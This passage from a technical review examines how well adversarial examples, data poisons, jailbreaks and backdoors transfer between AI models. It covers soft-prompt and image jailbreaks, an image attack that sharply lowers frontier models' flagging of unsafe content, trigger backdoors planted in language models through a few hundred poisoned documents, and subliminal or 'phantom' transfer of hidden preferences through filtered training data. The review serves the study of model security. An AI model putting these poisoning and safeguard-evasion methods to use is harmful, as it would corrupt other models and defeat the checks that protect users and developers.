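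Published success rates exaggerate the difference, though. Many come from untargeted attacks, which count any wrong label as a success, whereas the poisoner needs the model to label the frog a ship. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an early argument, based on ImageNet experiments, that targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen label, are much harder to transfer. Tests of adversarial examples also often allow pixel changes of up to 16 brightness steps, twice the limit in the 2021 poisoning benchmark. Adversarial examples don't always transfer better than poisons, either. Suciu and colleagues found the reverse in their experiments.

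### What queries add

An attacker can often send an adversarial example to the trained model and see its output. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* distinguishes black-box attacks that use the victim model's scores, attacks that use only its predicted labels, and attacks that rely on transfer alone. With enough queries, an attacker can estimate which pixel changes help without using a substitute model.

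An attacker who can make even a few queries can discard the images that fail. If each of five candidate images had an independent 30% chance of working, at least one would work with probability $1-0.7^5\approx 83\%$. In practice, candidates tend to fail together, so the gain is smaller.

A few queries to the victim may be useful mainly for checking whether an adversarial image works. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that build an image on several substitutes and then use the victim's answers to refine it. The refinement brought little or no benefit, and it was better to query the victim only to see whether an image had worked. A poisoner usually can't make even that check.

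### Shared directions and shared features

One possible explanation for why a change made on one network pushes an image the right way in another is that the networks have similar decision boundaries. Overshooting and querying don't explain this. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for many perpendicular directions in which a small step from an image fools a network. They found that these directions span a subspace of about 25 dimensions, and that separately trained networks share a significant part of it. They also found that the networks' decision boundaries lie close together, both in directions that fool a network and in harmless ones. Demontis and colleagues describe this as different models learning intersecting boundaries.

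This overlap is unlikely to be an accident. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and two random 25-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space almost never share a direction. The shared directions must come from something the networks have in common.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the common cause is the data. They use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, not just for the outputs of a feature extractor. With two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if

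$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,$$

and it is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

Some features meet only the first condition. They predict the label on ordinary images, but a change too small for a human to notice can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks use these fragile features too. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same ones, so a change that reverses them makes both networks misclassify the image.

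To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image so that one network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a human, nearly all the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered test photographs far better than chance, so the small pixel changes must have carried real information about the classes.

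The two accounts are mostly complementary. Shared subspaces describe where two networks' weaknesses overlap, and shared fragile features explain why they would. The accounts differ on networks that learn from the same data but use different parts of it. If the feature account is right, transfer should fall when the victim and the substitute rely on different fragile features, even if both are equally accurate.

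The feature account may also explain why a poison's changes can carry over without making the attack succeed. Training on a ship photograph with a frog's fragile features and the label "ship" leads the victim to associate those features with ships. But training on ordinary frogs leads it to associate them with frogs, and the frog-and-ship experiments used about 50 frogs and only five poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues found that nearby frogs were the main reason their attacks failed, which fits this explanation.

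### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues analyse both kinds of attack with the same three quantities. Let $\hat\ell$ be the substitute's loss on an image with its correct label, and $\ell$ the victim's. The attacker wants a high loss and may change the image by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the best choice on the substitute is a step along its gradient with respect to the pixels,

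$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|}.$$

The victim's loss then rises by about

$$\Delta\ell\approx\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell=\varepsilon\;\underbrace{\|\nabla_x\ell\|}_{S}\;\underbrace{\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell\cdot\nabla_x\ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|}}_{R}.$$

$S$ is the size of the victim's gradient, which measures how vulnerable the victim is to any small change. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 if the attacker has the victim itself, so it is also the share of the white-box effect that remains when the attacker uses a different network.

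The third quantity is the variability of the substitute's loss when the attacker retrains the substitute on different data $\mathcal D$ from the same source:

$$V=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2 .$$

If $V$ is large, the image that looks best on one substitute may be a quirk of its training set.

The formula shows why adversarial examples can transfer even between networks that agree poorly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 0.02. An alignment of 0.2 is far above chance but keeps only a fifth of the white-box effect. That is still enough if the white-box attack pushes the image five times as far as necessary.

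The rotations in Gupta and colleagues' theorem do not affect pixel gradients. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient with respect to the pixels, so $R=1$.

### The best substitute for a poison

For poisons, Demontis and colleagues replace the loss on the altered image with the loss $L$ on clean images after the victim has trained on the poison $p$. If $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and training ends at a minimum with weights $w$, the gradient that matters is

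$$\nabla_p L=-\big(\nabla_p\nabla_w\mathcal L\big)\big(\nabla_w^2\mathcal L\big)^{-1}\nabla_w L .$$

From right to left, the three factors measure how the attacker's loss depends on the weights, how far the trained weights move when the training gradient changes slightly, and how the poison's pixels change that gradient. The substitute and victim models can differ in each, whereas an adversarial example depends on only one gradient.

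Demontis and colleagues compared weakly and strongly regularised versions of each kind of model. Regularisation penalises large weights, which makes the learned function smoother, and they call a weakly regularised model more complex. For adversarial examples, they used handwritten 8s and 9s and gave the substitute and victim models separate sets of 5,900 training images. Strongly regularised substitutes were the best on average, even when trained on only a fifth of their images. The main findings also held for malicious Android apps.

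For poisons, the best substitutes were generally the ones that matched the victim's complexity. The attacker added up to 125 poisoning points to 500 training digits, which raised the overall error on test images. Substitutes of matching complexity had gradients that aligned better with the victim's, and this alignment mattered more than variability. With support vector machines, poisons made on more variable substitutes even transferred better.

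The rule has exceptions. Attacks made on strongly regularised logistic and ridge classifiers, two other simple linear models, transferred better to linear victims whatever the victims' complexity. On photographs of faces, complex and simple substitutes did about equally well on average, perhaps because there were only 300 training images. An attack made on a substitute sometimes did more damage than one made on the victim itself, which can happen when the substitute is smoother, so the search for an attack is less likely to get stuck.

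If the rule holds more widely, a poisoner needs to know how strongly the victim is regularised, while an attacker making adversarial examples can reasonably use a smooth substitute against almost any victim. The gradient-matching results loosely fit this, since success on VGG11 rose sharply only when the ensemble included VGG11s.

However, the evidence comes from much simpler models. Demontis and colleagues used neural networks only as victims, because the nested optimisation needed to make poisons on them was too difficult. They found that neural networks were fairly resistant to poisons from strongly regularised linear models, and suggest that a large-capacity network can fit a few odd examples without changing how it classifies the rest. The attacks also aimed for general damage instead of one chosen error, so the results apply to clean-label poisons only by analogy.

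### From convolutional networks to transformers

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* shows how far transfer can fall when the victim is a different kind of network. The 2026 benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and limits the change to each pixel to 16. Its basic ensemble attack makes adversarial examples on four convolutional networks, which process an image with small sliding filters. When any wrong label counted as a success, the examples fooled those four networks 99.4% to 100% of the time. The success rate fell to 32.2% on ViT, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. It was between 53% and 68% on three other transformers.

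The basic ensemble never made ViT predict a chosen wrong label, and it succeeded less than 1% of the time on the other transformers. The table compares it with three newer attacks. MBA samples many variants of a trained network, L2T searches for the best combination of image transformations, and OPS combines transformations with random disturbances. Swin is another transformer.

| Attack | Any wrong label: ViT | Any wrong label: Swin | Chosen label: ViT | Chosen label: Swin |
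|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ensemble | 32.2% | 65.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| MBA | 53.7% | 82.1% | 14.8% | 52.3% |
| L2T, made on one ResNet-50 | 63.2% | 86.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |
| OPS, made on one ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 96.3% | 13.0% | 24.8% |

The 32.2% therefore reflects the limits of a simple method, and a single convolutional network provides enough information to fool a transformer most of the time. But an attack's success at causing any wrong label is a poor guide to its success at causing a chosen one. OPS does far better than L2T when any wrong label counts, but far worse when the attacker chooses the label. The chosen-label columns are the closer comparison for poisons, and in those columns even the basic ensemble does worse on ViT than most poisoning attacks did on unknown networks in the 2021 benchmark.

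Some of the untargeted rates also include ordinary mistakes, because the benchmark counts every wrong label on an altered image, even if the victim would also have misclassified the original. Against one adversarially trained network, many weak attacks score between 39% and 41%, including one that fools ViT only 7.6% of the time. That range is probably close to the network's error rate on unaltered images.

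Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They argue that a change of 16 steps can lower accuracy by spoiling the image, without exploiting any weakness that the networks share. They therefore prefer a limit of 4 and count only images that every compared system classifies correctly before the attack. At that limit, most targeted attacks transfer almost 0% of the time.

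### Is the substitute more important than the method?

Brau and colleagues conclude that success depends mostly on the choice of substitutes, and that the substitutes' similarity explains more of the reported gains than the algorithm's design. They compared attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attacks were highly successful with similar networks and much less so with ensembles from different families. The more elaborate methods even did worse than simple baselines. Brau and colleagues report this shortfall for diverse or mismatched substitutes in their poster, and for every scenario in their conference slides.

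Brau and colleagues' conclusion is best limited to the methods they tested, which were mainly ensemble methods that query the victim. This limit reconciles it with the benchmark above, where attacks made on the same ResNet-50 range from under 10% to over 90% on ViT, because the largest gains there came from methods that transform the image or disturb the substitute during the search.

Transfer can also depend on how similar the substitute and victim are in robustness, not just in architecture. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred weakly between two networks with the same architecture when only one had been trained to resist attacks, while transfer could be stronger between robust networks with different architectures. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks against eight defences on ImageNet and found that even the most advanced attacks had limited success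 against simple adversarially trained models. Success depended significantly on how closely the substitute's robustness matched the victim's. When the victim is defended, a matching substitute can therefore matter for adversarial examples as well as for poisons.

Similar defences may also have the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples against one purifier, a defence that cleans an image before passing it to a classifier, and tested them on other purifiers. The examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a pixel limit of 4. However, all the purifiers fed the same classifier, so the attack had to transfer to a different purifier but not to an unknown classifier.

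### The same ten networks, attacked in two places

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s from different seeds and ran the same experiment on hidden layers and on pixels, which allows a more direct comparison. In both cases, they took 20 images from one class and searched for a single change that would move all of them into a chosen wrong class. The changes to hidden layers mostly failed on other networks.

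The pixel changes worked about as often, or slightly less often, on new networks as on the networks they came from. Allowing larger changes strengthened the attacks on the original networks but did not improve transfer. Using up to seven networks in the search did not improve transfer either, perhaps because the networks differed only in their seeds and one was representative enough.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks in data space can transfer, but attacks in representation space transfer only if the representations are geometrically aligned. Poisoners also change pixels, so this distinction alone doesn't explain why poisons fail. Gupta and colleagues' pixel attack differs from poisoning in that it needs only a wrong output, not a particular position in feature space.

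#### Soft prompts and similarity

Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on language models with soft prompts. A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors that enters the model before the user's text and need not correspond to any words. They optimised 80 such vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then gave them to other models whose internal vectors had the same length. They tested eight language models in three groups and repeated each attack five times. How well the prompts worked on the original model varied a lot, and they were overwhelmingly ineffective on the others.

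Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on another of these models as on the one they came from.

| | Fine-tuned siblings | Independently developed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | above 0.9 | below 0.05 |
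| CKA | above 0.99 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |
| Do soft prompts transfer? | Consistently | Almost never |

The researchers measured cosine similarity and CKA on 100 text samples. Cosine similarity compares each sample's vector across the two models, so it is low if the models use different coordinates. CKA ignores rotations, so two models can have a high CKA even if a vector from one is meaningless in the other. Soft prompts consist of such vectors, so cosine similarity is the better guide to whether they will transfer.

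The highest CKA scores also need caution. With only 100 samples and far more features, CKA can be high even for unrelated representations, as Gröger and colleagues showed. Gupta and colleagues call their similarity measures heuristic and say neither is proven to predict transfer. The siblings also share nearly all their weights, which makes them a very easy case, much closer to each other than two networks trained from different seeds.

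### Image jailbreaks that do not transfer

A puzzle about vision-language models, which take images as well as text, prompted this work. Text jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content it has learned to refuse, often transfer between language models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks also transfer. According to Gupta and colleagues, the images showed little or no transfer to any new model, even when optimised on eight diverse models at once. Rando and colleagues (2024) independently found similar results with the Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start.

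Schaeffer and colleagues used models that join a vision encoder to a language model through a projector, which converts the encoder's features into vectors the language model can take as input. Gupta and colleagues attacked 16 such models with text alone, optimising each text on two models and testing it on the other 14. Success on a new model ranged from 0% to 100%. It tended to be higher when the models shared a language model, while a shared vision encoder made little difference.

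They then compared the models' internal vectors for 100 CIFAR-10 images. No two models had similar vectors just after the projector, but by the final layer, the vectors of models with the same language model were highly similar again. Changes made directly to the projector's output, and optimised only against the language model that follows, also transferred. The projector therefore seems to be where image jailbreaks lose their effect.

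Gupta and colleagues infer from this that an image acts on a vision-language model like a change to its internal representation, even though the attacker alters only pixels. Counting a pixel change as a representation-space attack stretches the original distinction. One then has to know where the networks differ before classifying an attack, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The similarity test is also narrow, since 100 tiny photographs may not show how the models represent an image designed as a jailbreak.

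### Making frontier models describe another picture

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report far better transfer to commercial models in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, but their attack has a different goal. It makes small changes to one photograph so that a model describes a second, unrelated photograph instead. For example, the model might describe an altered street scene as a market. To score an attempt, they have the victim model describe both the altered photograph and the second one, and a language model rates how similar the descriptions are from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counts as a success.

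With a pixel limit of 16, the attack succeeded 81.4% of the time on average across six frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. With a limit of 8, as in the 2021 poisoning benchmark, the average on those six models was 47.7%. Across all ten commercial models in the main test, the average with a limit of 16 was 77.1%. Few of these successes can be accidents, because two older attacks averaged only 2.1% and 0.6% on the same ten models.

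A jailbreak has to overcome a model's training to refuse, whereas here the model does what the user asks and describes an image, but gets the content wrong. This difference may explain why the projector is less of an obstacle. Every working projector has to pass on what the encoder extracts from an image, whatever coordinates its language model uses. A mistake about the content can therefore survive the conversion, while a finely tuned signal to the language model may not. Neither Nie and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tested this explanation directly.

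The mistake can still defeat a safety measure. Nie and colleagues asked models to flag images with unsafe content, such as violence. The attack reduced the share of images flagged from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably stop the attack.

#### Features that do carry over

This attack also works by matching features. Its substitutes are three versions of CLIP, which learned to place images near their captions in a shared space. The search moves the altered photograph towards the second photograph in that space. Matching features in a substitute can therefore work on an unknown model.

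Transfer also depends heavily on the attack method. With the same three substitutes and the same pixel limit, two earlier attacks that use only the last layer averaged 39.7% and 46.2% on the six models. Nie and colleagues use several late layers, compare images with captions as well as with other images, and penalise disagreement between substitutes. Their attack averaged 60% even with a single substitute. They also found that CKA between a substitute and a victim was highest between layers slightly before the last ones. If this also holds for image classifiers, feature collision targets a layer where networks' representations are less similar than they are slightly earlier.

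However, the standard of success is much looser than a poisoner's. A description can score above 0.5 if it captures the general content of the second photograph, even when the altered image is still far from that photograph in the victim's feature space. Nie and colleagues also did not train any model on their altered images.

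## Which poisoning attacks do carry over to other models?

An attacker can create a backdoor with a visible trigger without running calculations on a substitute network, which the image poisons that transferred badly required. The attacker pairs a rare phrase with an unusual output in the training data, and the victim model learns the pairing as it learns any other pattern.

A failed feature-collision poison teaches the victim little because it already fits its label. A trigger poison does not have this problem. A language model that has never seen the trigger gives the attacker's output $y^*$ almost no chance of following it. The training loss

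$$-\log p_\theta(y^*\mid \text{trigger})$$

is therefore high whatever the weights $\theta$ are, and training lowers it in any model capable of learning the pairing. The two image backdoors in the 2021 benchmark did poorly on unknown networks, but those attacks disguised the poisons by tuning them on a substitute.

### A fixed number of documents for models of different sizes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the largest test of a trigger backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter. The poisoned documents contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

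Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random positions. The researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They judged the attack's success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

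The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

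One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against the pairing. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

They found the same pattern with other models and behaviours:

- They continued the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with poisons that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen. When many poisons shared a training batch, the model needed more of them, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.
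- They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, gave similar results.

None of these poisons was fitted to a particular model's weights, so every model tested was in effect an unknown victim. But the 72 models differed mainly in size and amount of data, so they are better evidence about scale than about architecture. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training after pre-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

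### When the attacker chooses poisons on one model

A trigger backdoor can still depend on a substitute model if the attacker uses one to choose which examples to poison. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with three backdoors, which made it refuse harmless requests, output a destructive computer command or agree to harmful requests. Success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were poisoned, with the trigger, the intended output and the number of poisoned examples held fixed.

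Their selection method trains a small language model to predict how strong a set of poisons will be, using sets the researchers have already tested by fine-tuning the victim on them. With 1,500 such tests per backdoor, the selected sets succeeded 77% of the time on average, compared with 24% for a typical random set.

Muhamed and colleagues then fine-tuned nine other models on ten selected sets and ten random ones, all unchanged. Five of the models were other versions of Llama, and four came from the Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They compared the loss on the attacker's output when the trigger was present, where a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. The table shows the best result from each group, averaged over the nine models.

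| Behaviour | Loss, best random set | Loss, best selected set | Models on which the selected set won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 1.01 | 0.99 | 6 of 9 |
| Outputting a command | 1.36 | 1.34 | 4 of 9 |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 0.82 | 0.79 | 6 of 9 |

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that what makes a set effective partly generalises across architectures, but the evidence is weak. If selected and random sets were equally good, the selected ones would outperform the random ones on at least six of nine models about a quarter of the time. For refusals, nearly all of the average gain comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model used for selection. The average gain over the other eight models is about 0.001.

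The results also varied between models. For the command backdoor, the best selected set had a much lower loss than the best random set on Llama-3.2-3B (1.43 against 2.19) but a much higher one on Mistral-7B (0.44 against 0.006). The paper does not give success rates for these tests, so it is unclear how often the backdoors would have worked.

Even so, the test separates the effect of pairing a trigger with an output from the effect of choosing examples on one model, which an image poisoner cannot do. An attacker can pair the trigger with the output without a substitute model, and even random sets of examples produced a low loss on some models. The extra strength from choosing examples on one model mostly disappears on others, much as the strength of a feature collision does.

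Muhamed and colleagues also tested sets chosen by gradient-based influence scores. They computed the scores on ten models and tested each resulting set on all ten. For every model, the strongest set came from another model's scores. They take this as evidence that influence is specific to each model, but if that were the whole explanation, a model's own scores should have worked best. The scores may be poor predictors of which sets work.

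### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that does seem to depend on a particular model. A "teacher" model with a trait, such as a love of owls, generates data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model that trains on the data picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 study's main experiment, in which a teacher told to love owls generated sequences of numbers and filters removed any reference to the trait. The effect also appeared with computer code and written reasoning.

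*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the original study, by Cloud and colleagues, found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. In each case, the teacher and student came from the same base model. The effect almost vanished when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, according to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026).

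#### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a student that starts from the teacher's original weights. The main step is short. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change $d$ in those weights. On an unrelated input $x$, its output changes by about $Jd$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

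$$\Delta=\eta J^\top Jd, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\|Jd\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's change was itself a small gradient step, $d=-\alpha\nabla T(\theta_0)$, where $T$ is a loss that is low when a model has the trait, then the student's loss on the trait changes by approximately

$$\nabla T(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta=-\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\|Jd\|^2 .$$

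It falls unless $Jd=0$, which means that the teacher's output on $x$ shows no trace of the change.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how transfer can fail without a shared base. Suppose both weights start at 0, the model's preference for owls is $a$, and its output on an unrelated prompt is $a+b$. A teacher with $a=1$ and $b=0$ outputs 1 on that prompt. Gradient descent trains a student with the same base to output 1 by raising both weights to 0.5, which gives it half the teacher's preference for owls. A student with a different base might instead output $b-a$ on the same prompt. Training it to output 1 would move its weights to $a=-0.5$ and $b=0.5$, which lowers its preference for owls.

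The theorem guarantees only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps start from different weights, so they may not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if that change was large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that alignment weakens when the student trains on far fewer outputs than the last hidden layer has features.

There is some evidence that the alignment lasts. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a student network for handwritten digits that learned only from teacher outputs that don't represent any digit. The gradient for matching the teacher stayed weakly aligned with the gradient for the trait throughout training, and this alignment contributed to the student acquiring the trait.

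#### An explanation from steering vectors

The theorem is about matching a teacher's outputs, whereas the language-model students were trained on text sampled from the teacher. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation closer to that setting. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts largely like a steering vector in the teacher, which is a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They also found that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers.

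Adding such a vector changes what the teacher writes about animals, and any model could learn from that change. It also changes the numbers the teacher writes, but in ways specific to the teacher. Filtering removes the text about animals and leaves the numbers, so a student with different internals has little to learn from.

To test this, Blank and colleagues checked whether steering a model towards a trait helps it predict text biased by the same trait. Steering helped Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B most reliably when each predicted its own text. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the researchers measured prediction and did not train one model on the other's numbers.

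*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the teacher as a random network that scrambles its bias into the data. Only a student with the same structure can recover that bias from the data. This would also explain earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

#### Weaker transfer between different models

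A shared starting point now looks helpful but not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small open models that had no chat training. They varied the random starting weights, training data order, model size and architecture, then counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

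| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
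| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the animal, compared with its own control. Every row contains far more successes than chance would produce, so some of the signal transfers between models. But the typical gain is tiny unless the models share a base. In Pythia, the strongest results between different models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

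Part of the signal is simple enough for another model to use. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number came first in an answer. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, this preserved 40–92% of the transfer. In OLMo it preserved 5–36%. Number frequencies do not depend on the order of the sequence, which may explain why shuffling was more destructive in earlier work on other models.

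A shared base no longer gave an advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. The trait then passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these probabilities include the teacher's raised probability for the animal's name, and removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced transfer in a related test. A poisoner who can only plant text could not use this method, because the victim would have to run the attacker's model during training.

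### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues modified subliminal learning so that it works across model families. Their teacher model answers ordinary instructions instead of generating numbers. A hidden instruction tells it to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and a visible one asks for very short answers. Filters then remove any answer that mentions the subject or in which a language model detects positive sentiment towards it.

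The researchers used two teachers, four students and a standard set of 52,000 instructions. After training, they asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "What is your favourite country?" and counted how often it named the subject. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction named it at most 2% of the time.

| Teacher | Subject | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
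|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ronald Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 96% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ronald Reagan | 92% | 42% | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 90% | 62% | 10% | 28% |

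The average over all 32 runs is 44%. The paper gives 51%, which matches the average for the Gemma-3 teacher alone. Gemma-3's data worked about as well on the other three students (50% on average) as on Gemma-3 itself (52%). GPT-4.1's data worked 70% of the time on GPT-4.1 but only 26% of the time on the others. Draganov and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin data failed because the model would not adopt the persona.

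Three more students, trained on 20,000 answers from Gemma-3, also picked up the preferences. The rates were 74% for Reagan and 40% for Catholicism on Llama-3.1-8B, 96% and 12% on Qwen3-14B, and 6% and 38% on Gemma-4-12B. Gemma-4 is the student closest to the teacher by name, so how closely two models are related does not predict success here.

#### A different channel

Phantom Transfer probably relies on a different channel from number sequences, so it doesn't contradict the original finding that those largely fail to transfer between models. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations from their pre-training text, which link subtle wording and framing to particular subjects. A teacher model biased toward the United Kingdom might write "bin liners" where another would write "trash bags", and any model trained on enough English text could associate that wording with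 the United Kingdom.

Two results fit this explanation. After another model had paraphrased every answer, the attack still worked 36% of the time, averaged over students and subjects. Paraphrasing should disrupt signals in a teacher's exact choice of words more than signals in meaning. Answers to open-ended requests, which give the teacher more freedom, also poisoned the student much more effectively. With 5,000 of these answers, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended requests.

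The answers also contain a weak but detectable trace of the subject. Draganov and colleagues trained a small model to classify single answers as clean or as written for one of the four subjects. It was right 40% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A filter built with full knowledge of the attack flagged at most 6% of the answers, and removing those did not stop the attack.

The two channels may operate together. GPT-4.1's data could affect GPT-4.1 much more strongly because of the model-specific signal of ordinary subliminal learning, while the shared associations account for the weaker effect on other students. Gemma-3 shows no such difference, so this explanation is uncertain.

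One experiment is hard to explain by simple associations. Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector instead of an instruction to make a model write in favour of a subject, and they did not filter the results. Although the text openly praised the subject, student models trained on it named the subject or something closely related less than 20% of the time in most tests. They call this confusing and say that the features responsible for the transfer are still unknown.

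#### How practical is the attack?

The main experiments favour the attacker, who controls every answer in the fine-tuning data. Diluting the poison with clean answers can weaken the attack. Its success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found that for trigger backdoors, the number mattered rather than the share. A likely reason is that training on ordinary answers moves the student back towards its usual preferences, whereas ordinary text doesn't contain the rare trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the backdoor.

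The attack's success also depends on which person it targets. In a test with 30 public figures, the largest student, Gemma-3-27B, became at least 10 percentage points more likely to name 11 of them. Each of the two smaller students did so for six. The attack tended to work best for people the student already favored, such as Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela, and had no effect for several others.

The poison may also be easier to notice than the filter results suggest. GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on Gemma-3's clean answers, but only 23–36% after training on its poisoned ones. A developer who compared the two scores would see that something was wrong. The drop was only 7 to 14 points when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. Each rate comes from a single training run, so small differences between pairs of models may be due to chance.

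## Do image cloaks work against models built after them?

Some people poison their own photos or artwork by altering them slightly before posting them, so that a model trained on the pictures will fail to recognise their face or copy their style. These alterations, called cloaks, are the most public test of whether poisons work on unknown networks. Nobody can change a cloak after a stranger has downloaded the picture, and the stranger may not choose a network until years later. Fawkes, a tool for face photos, had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, and Glaze, a tool for artwork, had over 740,000 by June 2023.

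### How the cloaks work

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, start with a photo $x$ of the user and a photo $z$ of someone with very different features. They then look for a small change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(z)\|$$

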